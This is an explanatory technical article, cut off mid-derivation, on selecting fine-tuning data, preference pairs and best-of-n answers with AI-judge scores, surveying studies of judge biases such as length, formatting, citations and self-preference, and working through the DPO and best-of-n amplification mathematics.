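# Selecting fine-tuning data and best-of-n responses with AI-judge preferences, and the risk of reinforcing the judge's biases

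## How an AI judge's preferences are used to select data and answers

An AI judge is a language model that scores other models' answers or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to compare finished models. They can also use a judge's preferences to select the examples a new model is trained on, or to choose which of several candidate answers a user receives.

Developers use AI judges during post-training. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a model that can continue a text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training often follows, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Both steps require telling good answers from bad ones for tens or hundreds of thousands of prompts.

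A language model picks each word partly at random, so it is easy to get different answers by running the same prompt repeatedly. The model that produces these answers, before any selection or further training, is called the base policy.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to clean with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. The base policy writes four answers, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10.

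| Answer | Words | Content | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | No, the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas | 6 |
| B | 80 | The same, plus what to do if you have already mixed them | 8 |
| C | 130 | B's content under headings, with the warning repeated | 9 |
| D | 20 | Yes, in small amounts (wrong) | 2 |

The simplest use of these scores is to send the user answer C. This is best-of-n sampling, here with n = 4. It leaves the model unchanged, and every question requires writing and judging four answers. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, distinguish best-of-n with a separately trained scorer from a variant in which the language model picks among the candidates.

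A developer can instead put the high-scoring answers into a fine-tuning set. With a threshold of 8, the set includes B and C but not A and D. If the developer keeps only the top answer to each prompt and trains the base policy on it, the procedure is called rejection sampling. It trains the model to produce on the first try the kind of answer it previously produced one time in four.

The scores can also produce a preference pair, with C labelled "chosen" and D "rejected". Preference training then makes answers like C more likely relative to answers like D. D is wrong, but it is also 110 words shorter than C and has no headings, and the label doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

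The same scores can be used to select data for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each instruction and scored them once. They kept the top answer for supervised fine-tuning and paired it with the bottom one for preference training. A bias in the scorer would therefore affect both datasets.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

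An AI judge uses the least compute when it scores each answer on its own. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reprints a widely used prompt for this, written by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. It instructs the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then to give a brief explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. Because the criteria include depth and detail, a judge that gives longer answers higher marks may partly be following instructions.

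In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can change the verdict, so careful users ask twice, swapping the order the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,120 pairs and found that the two verdicts differed in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the much weaker Llama 3 8B. One remedy is to discard the pairs with contradictory verdicts. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) kept 307 of 382 pairs this way and used their labels directly for preference training. Swapping detects only biases that depend on position, so it would not expose a judge that always picked the longer answer.

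The number of judge calls also grows quickly with the number of answers. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses only 16 calls by arranging the answers in a ring and comparing neighbours, so that each answer appears once in first place and once in second.

A rubric breaks the verdict into separate criteria. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the judge receives two answers and a numbered list of criteria, and picks a winner or declares a tie on each one. The prompt also tells the judge not to infer quality from position, length or formatting alone. Rubrics seem to make judges more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had judges write their own rubric first, the rate of contradictory verdicts after swapping the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided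 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe such criteria, though often only in part.

All these methods work with a prompted judge, meaning a general-purpose language model with instructions. Developers instead train a reward model on preference labels to give any answer a single score. It needs no written criteria because it learns its standard from the labels, but changing that standard generally means training it again, whereas a prompted judge only needs a new prompt. *PiKa* used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, while *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) trained its own to score answers for its writing pairs.

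The boundary between reward models and AI judges has blurred recently. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a "generative reward model", a large language model further trained to act as a judge. It writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them. The discussion below treats reward models as one kind of judge and notes where a study used one.

### What preference training does with the labels

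Most of the recipes in this field train on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods first fitted a reward model to the pairs and then trained the language model to earn high rewards. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly, by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{R_w}{R_l}\right)\right], \qquad R_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

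Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $D$ is the set of all such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The ratio $R_w$ is therefore the factor by which training has changed the probability of the chosen answer, and $R_l$ is the same factor for the rejected one. The logarithms are natural, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

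At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for any $\beta$. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the odds between them shift by a factor of 4. With $\beta = 0.5$, this lowers the loss to about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, it lowers the loss to about 0.63, and the odds would have to shift by a factor of 1,024 to reach 0.41. A small $\beta$ thus allows, and in effect encourages, a much larger change in the model.

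The model implicitly assigns an answer the reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that DPO is, at its core, still learning a reward model. If the labels come from an AI judge, the model fits that judge's preferences, including any biases. The formula does not include the judge's scores, so a pair scored 9 and 2 counts exactly as much as a pair scored 7 and 6, unless the developer filters pairs by score gap.

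### Where AI labels came from, and why developers use them

Preference training began with human labels. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which Li and colleagues credit with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model identifies harmful content and produces the preference labels for training. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by a language model, and showed that strong models' judgments correlate with human preferences. That same year, UltraFeedback, from Cui and colleagues, made AI judging a method for producing preference data, in which a varied pool of models answers each prompt and a judge scores the answers. The preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two open model families, came from the same kind of process.

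AI judges are appealing in large part because they save time. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate-level researchers to compare answers to 50 questions. Each comparison took an average of 7.3 minutes when the answers came from models of different strength, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one model. A current DPO dataset may hold 150,000 pairs from a single model. At 10.4 minutes per pair, judging each pair once would take a person about 26,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Smaller projects have little choice but to use AI judges. The *CantoneseLLM v2* project (2026), which produced a pair of models for a language with few resources, could not afford to collect human preference labels.

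The other argument for using an AI judge is that it agrees with people, which is harder to assess because people disagree with each other. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates between human annotators of 66% in AlpacaFarm, a well-known dataset, and 63% in MT-Bench. In their own tests, the best judges, including GPT-5, contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but human annotators did so on about a third of complex ones, so replacing people with a judge loses no consistency by that measure.

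Li and colleagues are more doubtful about selection. They accept AI judges for evaluating models or building datasets, where errors can average out, but not for picking the better answer in an individual case. When Llama 3 8B chose among three of its own answers to grade-school maths problems, it was right 84.99% of the time, compared with 82.47% when it answered once. At least one of the three answers was right 91.74% of the time, so the model's choice captured only part of the possible gain. On a set of programming problems, choosing made the results slightly worse.

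An AI judge's errors average out over a large dataset only if they are random. If the judge favours long answers on every prompt, a bigger dataset only makes that bias easier for the model to learn.

### A recipe from 2026

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents the full post-training of a family of open Japanese models. The post-training consists of SFT followed by DPO, with no reinforcement learning, and an AI judge selects the data for both stages. The judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Licensing limited the choice of judge. The project excludes OpenAI's proprietary models, Claude and Llama from its data pipeline because their terms restrict what others may do with the output or leave this unclear.

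For most of the SFT data, gpt-oss-120b first writes a chain of reasoning and a final answer to each prompt. The same model then rates each sample from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers keep only samples that score 5 on all five scales. Of 50,000 prompts from one mathematics source, between 27,040 and 35,774 remained after this and two simpler filters, depending on how much reasoning the developers requested. The model is rating its own output, which matters if judges give higher scores to text like their own.

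For DPO, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer is labeled chosen and the lowest rejected. Liu and colleagues keep a pair only if the top score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. To limit length bias, they also discard any pair in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which would rule out pairing C and D from the bleach example. For prompts about safety, the judge uses a separate prompt and a scale from 1 to 5. This process yields 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, and both models are trained with $\beta = 0.5$.

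The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) report describes another way to build preference pairs. For the Instruct models, a GPT judge scores answers from a pool of models. The developers first tried updating the older pipeline with a newer judge and better models in the pool, but the average benchmark score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. They suspected that the answers were now all too good to offer much contrast. The average rose to 57.4 when they included weak models in every pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. According to the report, the judge tends to prefer longer answers, so the developers limited the length difference in chat pairs to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the later reinforcement learning stage, another judge, Qwen3 32B, scores open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1.

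### Judge bias, drift and amplification

In the bleach example the judge picked the longest answer, but that alone does not show a bias, because selecting for quality can also favour longer answers. Answer B is arguably the best of the four, since a person who has already mixed the two liquids needs to know to leave the room. A chemist choosing for the user would have picked it, and at 80 words it is longer than the set's average of 60.

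To separate the two, one needs a feature and a reference judgement. A feature is any measurable property of an answer, such as its length, its use of headings or how confident it sounds. The reference judgement is the standard for assessing the judge, such as human ratings, a known correct answer or a unit test (a small program that checks whether code works). Judge bias is a systematic preference for a feature beyond what the feature adds to quality, as measured by the reference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures length bias as the judge's preference for the longer answer minus the human preference for it. If people pick the longer answer in 60% of comparisons and the judge does so in 72%, the bias is 12 percentage points. This measure depends on the quality of the reference, and human raters may also favour long answers too much.

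Drift describes the output. It is the average of a feature after selection or training, minus its average under the base policy. Amplification is the part of the drift that goes in the direction of the judge's bias and exceeds what selection by the reference judgement would have caused. For a judge that leans towards more of a feature $f$,

$$\text{amplification} = (\bar f_{\text{judge}} - \bar f_{\text{base}}) - (\bar f_{\text{ref}} - \bar f_{\text{base}}) = \bar f_{\text{judge}} - \bar f_{\text{ref}},$$

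where the bars are averages under selection by the judge, under the base policy and under selection by the reference. In the example the judge's choice has 130 words, so the drift is 70 words. The chemist's choice would have produced a drift of 20, which leaves 50 words of amplification. A single prompt proves nothing, of course, and a real measurement averages over many.

A bias in the judge, a skew in the selected answers and a change in the trained model are separate findings, and none guarantees the next. A judge that favours long answers may not skew the selection if all the candidates are equally long, or if a cap like the one in LLM-jp-4 removes pairs with very different lengths. A training set may also lean towards long answers without making the model's own answers longer, which can only be checked by sampling new answers from the trained model.

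Drift can also come from the rule that turns a judge's scores into preference pairs. *CantoneseLLM v2* sampled four candidate answers to each prompt, two of them under an instruction to be extremely detailed, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to score them. The judge preferred the plain candidates, which for the larger model averaged 3.783 out of 5, against 3.527 for the detailed ones. But the pairing rule gave weight to length and required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. After DPO, the share of benchmark answers that consisted only of an option letter, as instructed, fell from 70% to 10%. The paper attributes this drop to the pairing rule. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether the judge also had a length bias, but an unbiased judge would not have prevented the drop.

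## What judges favour besides quality

Researchers measure a judge's biases by building pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in one feature, then comparing the judge's choices with people's.

### How to isolate a bias

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a judge favours Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat assistants use for headings, bold type and lists. The developer takes an answer in prose, adds Markdown without changing its content, and asks the judge to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge should call a tie or, if it has to choose, pick each version about half the time. The developer then swaps the order of the versions and asks again. People also choose between the same two versions to provide the reference judgement.

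A single score sums up the judge's choices:

$$b = P(\text{picks the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{picks the answer without it})$$

The score runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. A judge that picks Markdown in 80% of comparisons, picks prose in 10% and declares a tie in the rest scores +0.70.

Changing only one feature of an answer is hard, since adding jargon or caveats usually makes it longer too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) deals with this by having a language model rewrite answers twice. In the test for vagueness, the first rewrite is a broad overview that mentions many points without explaining any, and the second explains one point in depth at roughly the same length.

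A bias also differs from a plain mistake. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) count a bias only when a judge assesses a pair of responses correctly, then incorrectly after they add a feature irrelevant to the task. In their example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 is simply mistaken, because no irrelevant feature caused the error.

### Formatting, length and position in five judges

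*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports controlled tests of five judges, run between April and June 2025. It also compares nine debiasing strategies, but the scores below come from a plain prompt without debiasing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test pairs for 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and creative writing. Two people also judged 30 of the formatting pairs.

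| Judge | Score for Markdown over prose | Score for longer over shorter | Markdown chosen on the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | 57% |

Formatting had the largest effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, which would mean it picked the Markdown version 88% of the time if it never declared a tie. *From Lists to Emojis*, an earlier study discussed below, also found format preferences in GPT-4.

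The human figure of 57% is rough. One of the two annotators was Soumik, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and the annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely better than chance. If the true human rate were 70%, at the top of that margin, Llama's excess over it would almost disappear, but the excess for Claude and the two Gemini models would not. The low agreement also suggests that people have no strong shared preference between these versions, while four of the five judges do.

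The judges' format preferences vary widely by topic, which the averages don't show. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked Markdown every time. On creative writing, their preference scores were +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o clearly preferred prose (−0.45). Soumik suggests that headings and code blocks may help in technical answers, which would partly justify the judges' preference there. The human sample is too small to check this topic by topic.

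For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 by adding elaboration but no new facts. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer version. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one, but its score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts in 50 and could be chance. The gap between that score and Llama's +0.44 is much less likely to be chance.

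Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges preferred the longer version in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude's result on the padded answers therefore doesn't reflect a general bias against long answers.

Position bias was 0.04 or less for every judge, but this test used two identical answers, which makes a tie the obvious verdict. Order matters more when the answers differ, and a judge with no overall lean towards first place can still give verdicts that depend on the order. On 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro declared 12 ties when it saw each pair once. The number rose to 54 when Soumik showed it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Feng and colleagues' much higher contradiction rates, described earlier, also come from answers that differ.

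### Concrete detail, authority and apparent reflection

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges for 12 biases, sorted into four groups. The largest group concerns the surface of an answer: its length, formatting, confidence, emotional tone, concrete detail, appeals to authority and agreement with the user. The other three groups concern the context around the answers, the order of the answers, and statements about the author's gender or race.

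The test pairs come from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human preference labels. For the surface features, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. The table shows how often a judge that had been right about the original pair was wrong about the altered one.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Authority | Concrete detail | Apparent reflection | All biases tested |
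|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% | 45.5% | 13.5% | 35.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 42.4% | 75.1% | 19.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.2% | 42.2% | 20.9% | 15.9% | 33.7% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 7.9% | – | 11.4% |

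Concrete detail means specific numbers or technical terms, right or wrong. An answer might wrongly call 0.110 larger than 0.90 and then give an exact figure for the difference. Such detail misled Auto-J, a model trained specifically to judge, in three cases out of four, but hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the reflection test, Zhou and colleagues left both answers unchanged, put the better one first, and inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before the worse one to make it look like a considered correction. This changed a third of Qwen2.5 7B's correct verdicts but only 7.1% of those of Qwen3 8B, a later model of similar size. However, Qwen3 8B was far more sensitive to order, reversing 45.8% of its correct verdicts when the better answer moved from first place to second.

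The percentages overstate the bias of the stronger judges, because some verdicts on close pairs would change after any rewrite. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's changed from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of about 22%. For the Skywork reward model in the table, the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant.

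The way Zhou and colleagues filtered the pairs may also understate the bias. For the surface and identity tests, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro recheck the altered pairs and kept only those where it still agreed with the human label. This removes pairs in which the rewrite changed which answer was better, but also any pair in which the added feature led Gemini to prefer the worse answer.

A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its biases. On the unaltered pairs, the Skywork model was right 83.0% of the time, and another reward model of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, was right 83.1% of the time. On the altered pairs, the second model reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts, about twice the Skywork rate.

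### Citations

Citations are a harder case because a good scientific answer should have them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied existing comparisons of scientific answers, 12,249 from the SciArena dataset and 169 from ResearchQA, both of which include human choices. The researchers gave the same pairs to four open-weight judges and used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length and content held constant. The effects below are for an increase of one standard deviation. They are correlations, so they don't prove that citations caused the choices.

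On SciArena, people slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources (by 1.8 percentage points) and answers with fewer citations (by 3.5 points). All four judges favoured a wide range of sources more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork-Critic 70B, which was trained as a judge, marked down heavily cited answers by 12.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 2.1, while the number of citations had no significant effect on the preferences of Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 30B.

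On SciArena, people had no significant preference for longer answers, but Gemma and Qwen had a strong one. On ResearchQA, people favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, compared with 11.2 for Gemma and 5.9 for Qwen. Compared with people, both judges gave length too much weight on SciArena and apparently too little on ResearchQA, though 169 comparisons give only a rough estimate.

Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Wrong years or scrambled titles made every judge less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Yet plausible but incorrect past years put judges off more than impossible future years did. A judge that was checking the citations should have reacted more strongly to the future years. The human annotators could open the cited sources and the judges could not, which may explain some of the difference between them.

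### Biases found by automated search

All these tests begin with a feature that a researcher thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. The researchers start with seven known biases and use a helper model, Qwen2.5 72B, to add one of them to the worse answer of each pair. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its verdict. When the judge is wrong, the researchers ask it to explain its reasoning further, and the helper uses that explanation to propose new biases that might account for the mistake.

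Each proposal is then tested on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct labels. The helper rewrites the worse answers to include the proposed feature, and the proposal counts as a bias if the judge's error rate rises. The search found between 14 and 48 biases per judge. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the number fell with size, from 48 in the 1.5B model to 19 in the 14B model. The biases include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match a source text word for word, even when a paraphrase is just as good.

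These counts are probably too high. Any increase in errors counted, so some of the 48 may be due to chance. Length also explains much of the effect. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the rewrites raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but they also made the answers longer. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. Cutting may also have removed some of the added feature, so the remaining three-point increase could understate the feature's effect.

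The same method produced JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 hard pairs on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6 20.4%. Lai and colleagues kept only pairs that another model had already misjudged with the responses shown in either order, so these error rates show how badly a judge can fail rather than how often it fails in normal use. The biases used to build the pairs came from a 1.5B model, which suggests that a low-compute search on a small judge can expose weaknesses in much larger ones.

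Biases are harder to find in reward models because they output a number and no explanation. *RewardExplainer* (2026) presents a method that generates possible explanations for the scores and tests them by changing the answers. The method produced six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, which the paper describes as more specific than a general preference for length or confidence.

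### Self-preference

Judges often choose their own answers over another model's. This may be bias, but a strong model's answers may also be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judge pairs of their answers. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins, more than the 50.0% that Llama gave them. But three other models, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

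Chen and colleagues call the combined verdict of these outside models the gold judgement, and measure self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold rate. In their model, an unbiased judge picks the answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is its lead in quality and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. A self-preferring judge adds a bonus $b$ to its own answers, so

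$$\text{self-preference} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right],$$

averaged over prompts $x$. With a lead of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, the judge picks itself 82% of the time when it should do so 73% of the time, a difference of about 9 points. With a lead of 4, the same bonus adds less than 1 point, because the answer would nearly always have won anyway. The size of the score therefore depends on the opponent.

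The gold judgement comes from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues avoided judges from the same families as the models under test, because a judge may also favour other models from its own family. The gold judgement agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 instructions.

By this measure, small models favoured their own answers most. Qwen2.5 0.5B exceeded the gold rate for its own answers by 41.7 points, and the 14B version by only 2.1. Reasoning models were not clearly better. A Qwen 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning exceeded the gold rate by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary 32B model. Part of the effect came from style. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same style, the base Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2.

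The result for the smallest model has a simpler explanation. Its opponent was a 70B model that should win nearly every comparison, so a judge that chose at random would seem to favour itself by almost 50 points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Wherever a judge's own answer was the worse of the two, they replaced it with another model's answer that also lost to the same opponent, and asked the judge again. They counted as self-preference only how much more the judge favoured its own answer than the replacement.

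On Chen and colleagues' data, this reversed the trend. Qwen2.5 0.5B chose its own worse answer 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' worse answers just as often. The 14B and 32B models chose their own worse answers less often, 24.9% and 22.3% of the time, but 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points of those rates were specific to their own answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

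Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from the other models, in both orders. The paper measures self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer both times, minus how often it consistently chose a given answer when both came from other models.

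Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured their rivals' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between self-preference and capability. Of the 13 models that reliably recognised a much better answer, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. Scores also differed between versions of the same model, from +0.024 for the March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3 to +0.226 for the later DeepSeek-V3.2.

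Two AI judges decided which answers were equal, so any bias they share affects the results. Human experts agreed with them about whether answers were equal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Subtracting the baseline can only partly remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them. The baseline averages over other models' answers in every style, so a judge that both writes lists and likes lists will still choose its own answers more often than the baseline rate.

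Other evidence suggests that familiarity with a style doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persists when judges score against a rubric, and that it is stronger when a judge recognises its own output. The paper also compared answers that the judge found equally predictable. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one (1 means no self-preference).

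For selection, the cause of self-preference matters less than where the candidates come from. If a judge picks among answers from several models, as in the pools used for Olmo 3, self-preference can fill the training set with answers from the judge or in its style. If all the candidates come from the judge, self-preference raises their scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. But if answers only have to pass a fixed threshold, as with LLM-jp-4's fine-tuning data, a judge that overrates its own work would let weaker answers through.

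### Why old findings may not apply to a new judge

Subtracting a fixed penalty for length could offset a real bias when Llama 3.3 70B is the judge, but with Claude Sonnet 4, which showed no preference for length when tested on padded answers, it could favour answers that are too short. A judge's model family is not enough to decide whether it needs a correction, since the two DeepSeek versions differed. A test on one kind of question is not enough either, since GPT-4o's preference for formatting reversed between factual questions and creative writing.

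Many of the best-known results come from 2023 judges. The newer judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were much harder to mislead than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the strongest formatting preferences in Soumik's study belong to models from 2025. Soumik, Zhou and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-120b, the judge used for LLM-jp-4, so LLM-jp-4's developers could not have looked up its biases in those studies. They would have to measure them on their own prompts and candidate answers, comparing the judge's choices with human choices or known correct answers.

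## The mathematics of how selection enlarges a preference

A bias score describes a judge's preference in single comparisons, but the effect on the output also depends on the selection method and how strongly the developer selects. For example, a judge that picks formatted answers 65% of the time, when an unbiased judge would pick them 50% of the time, can raise their share from 30% to 36% under one selection procedure and to more than 99% under another.

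### Best-of-n as a change of weights

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact formula for the drift under best-of-n. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong, but the derivation holds for any feature.

For a single prompt, let $g(y)$ be the value of the feature in answer $y$, for instance 1 if the answer is formatted and 0 if it is plain. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that the judge scores no higher than $y$. An answer with $U = 0.9$ scores at least as high as 90% of the base policy's answers.

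Best-of-n returns $y$ if the policy samples it and the other $n-1$ samples all score lower. Each of them does so with probability $U(y)$, so all of them do with probability $U(y)^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be the winner, which adds a factor of $n$:

$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns } y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\cdot n\,U(y)^{n-1}$$

Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by $n\,U^{n-1}$. With four candidates, the multiplier is 0.5 for an answer of median rank, 2.9 for one at the 90th percentile and 4 for the best. With 16 candidates, the multipliers are 0.0005, 3.3 and 16.

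The average of the feature after selection is $n\,\mathbb{E}[g\,U^{n-1}]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the base policy. The rank $U$ of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of $U^{n-1}$ is $1/n$. Subtracting the base average gives the drift:

$$\bar g_{\text{best-of-}n} - \bar g_{\text{base}} = n\,\mathbb{E}[g\,U^{n-1}] - n\,\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[U^{n-1}] = n\,\text{Cov}(g,\,U^{n-1})$$

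The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to rank near the top. As $n$ grows, $U^{n-1}$ concentrates weight on a shrinking fraction of answers at the top, and lower-ranked answers stop mattering.

The proof assumes that no two answers tie, but a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 produces many ties. This is a small problem, because breaking ties at random has the same effect as adding a tiny random amount to every score, and the formula holds for the adjusted scores.

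### One step with a 65% preference

For a yes-or-no feature and two candidates, the formula becomes very simple. Let $p$ be the share of the base policy's answers that have the feature, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks the answer with the feature when only one of the two has it. Then

$$\text{drift} = 2\,p\,(1-p)\,(q - \tfrac12).$$

Suppose that 30% of the answers are formatted, that formatted and plain answers are equally good on average, and that the judge picks the formatted answer in 65% of mixed pairs. Best-of-2 then returns a formatted answer $0.30 + 2(0.30)(0.70)(0.15) = 36.3\%$ of the time. Both candidates are formatted 9% of the time, and exactly one is formatted 42% of the time. The judge picks the formatted answer in 65% of those mixed pairs, which adds 27.3% and gives the same total of 36.3%.

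Selection by quality alone would have left the share of formatted answers at 30%, so the whole 6.3-point increase is amplification. With two candidates, even a judge that always chose a formatted answer over a plain one would raise the share only to 51%, because both candidates are plain 49% of the time. If the developer trained the model to match the selected answers and then repeated the process, the next round would start from 36.3%.

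### The same preference under penalized training

Preference training has no such ceiling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, count DPO among several methods that try to solve one problem, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the base policy, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over answers from $\pi$. The exact solution multiplies the base probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The drift is again a covariance under the base policy:

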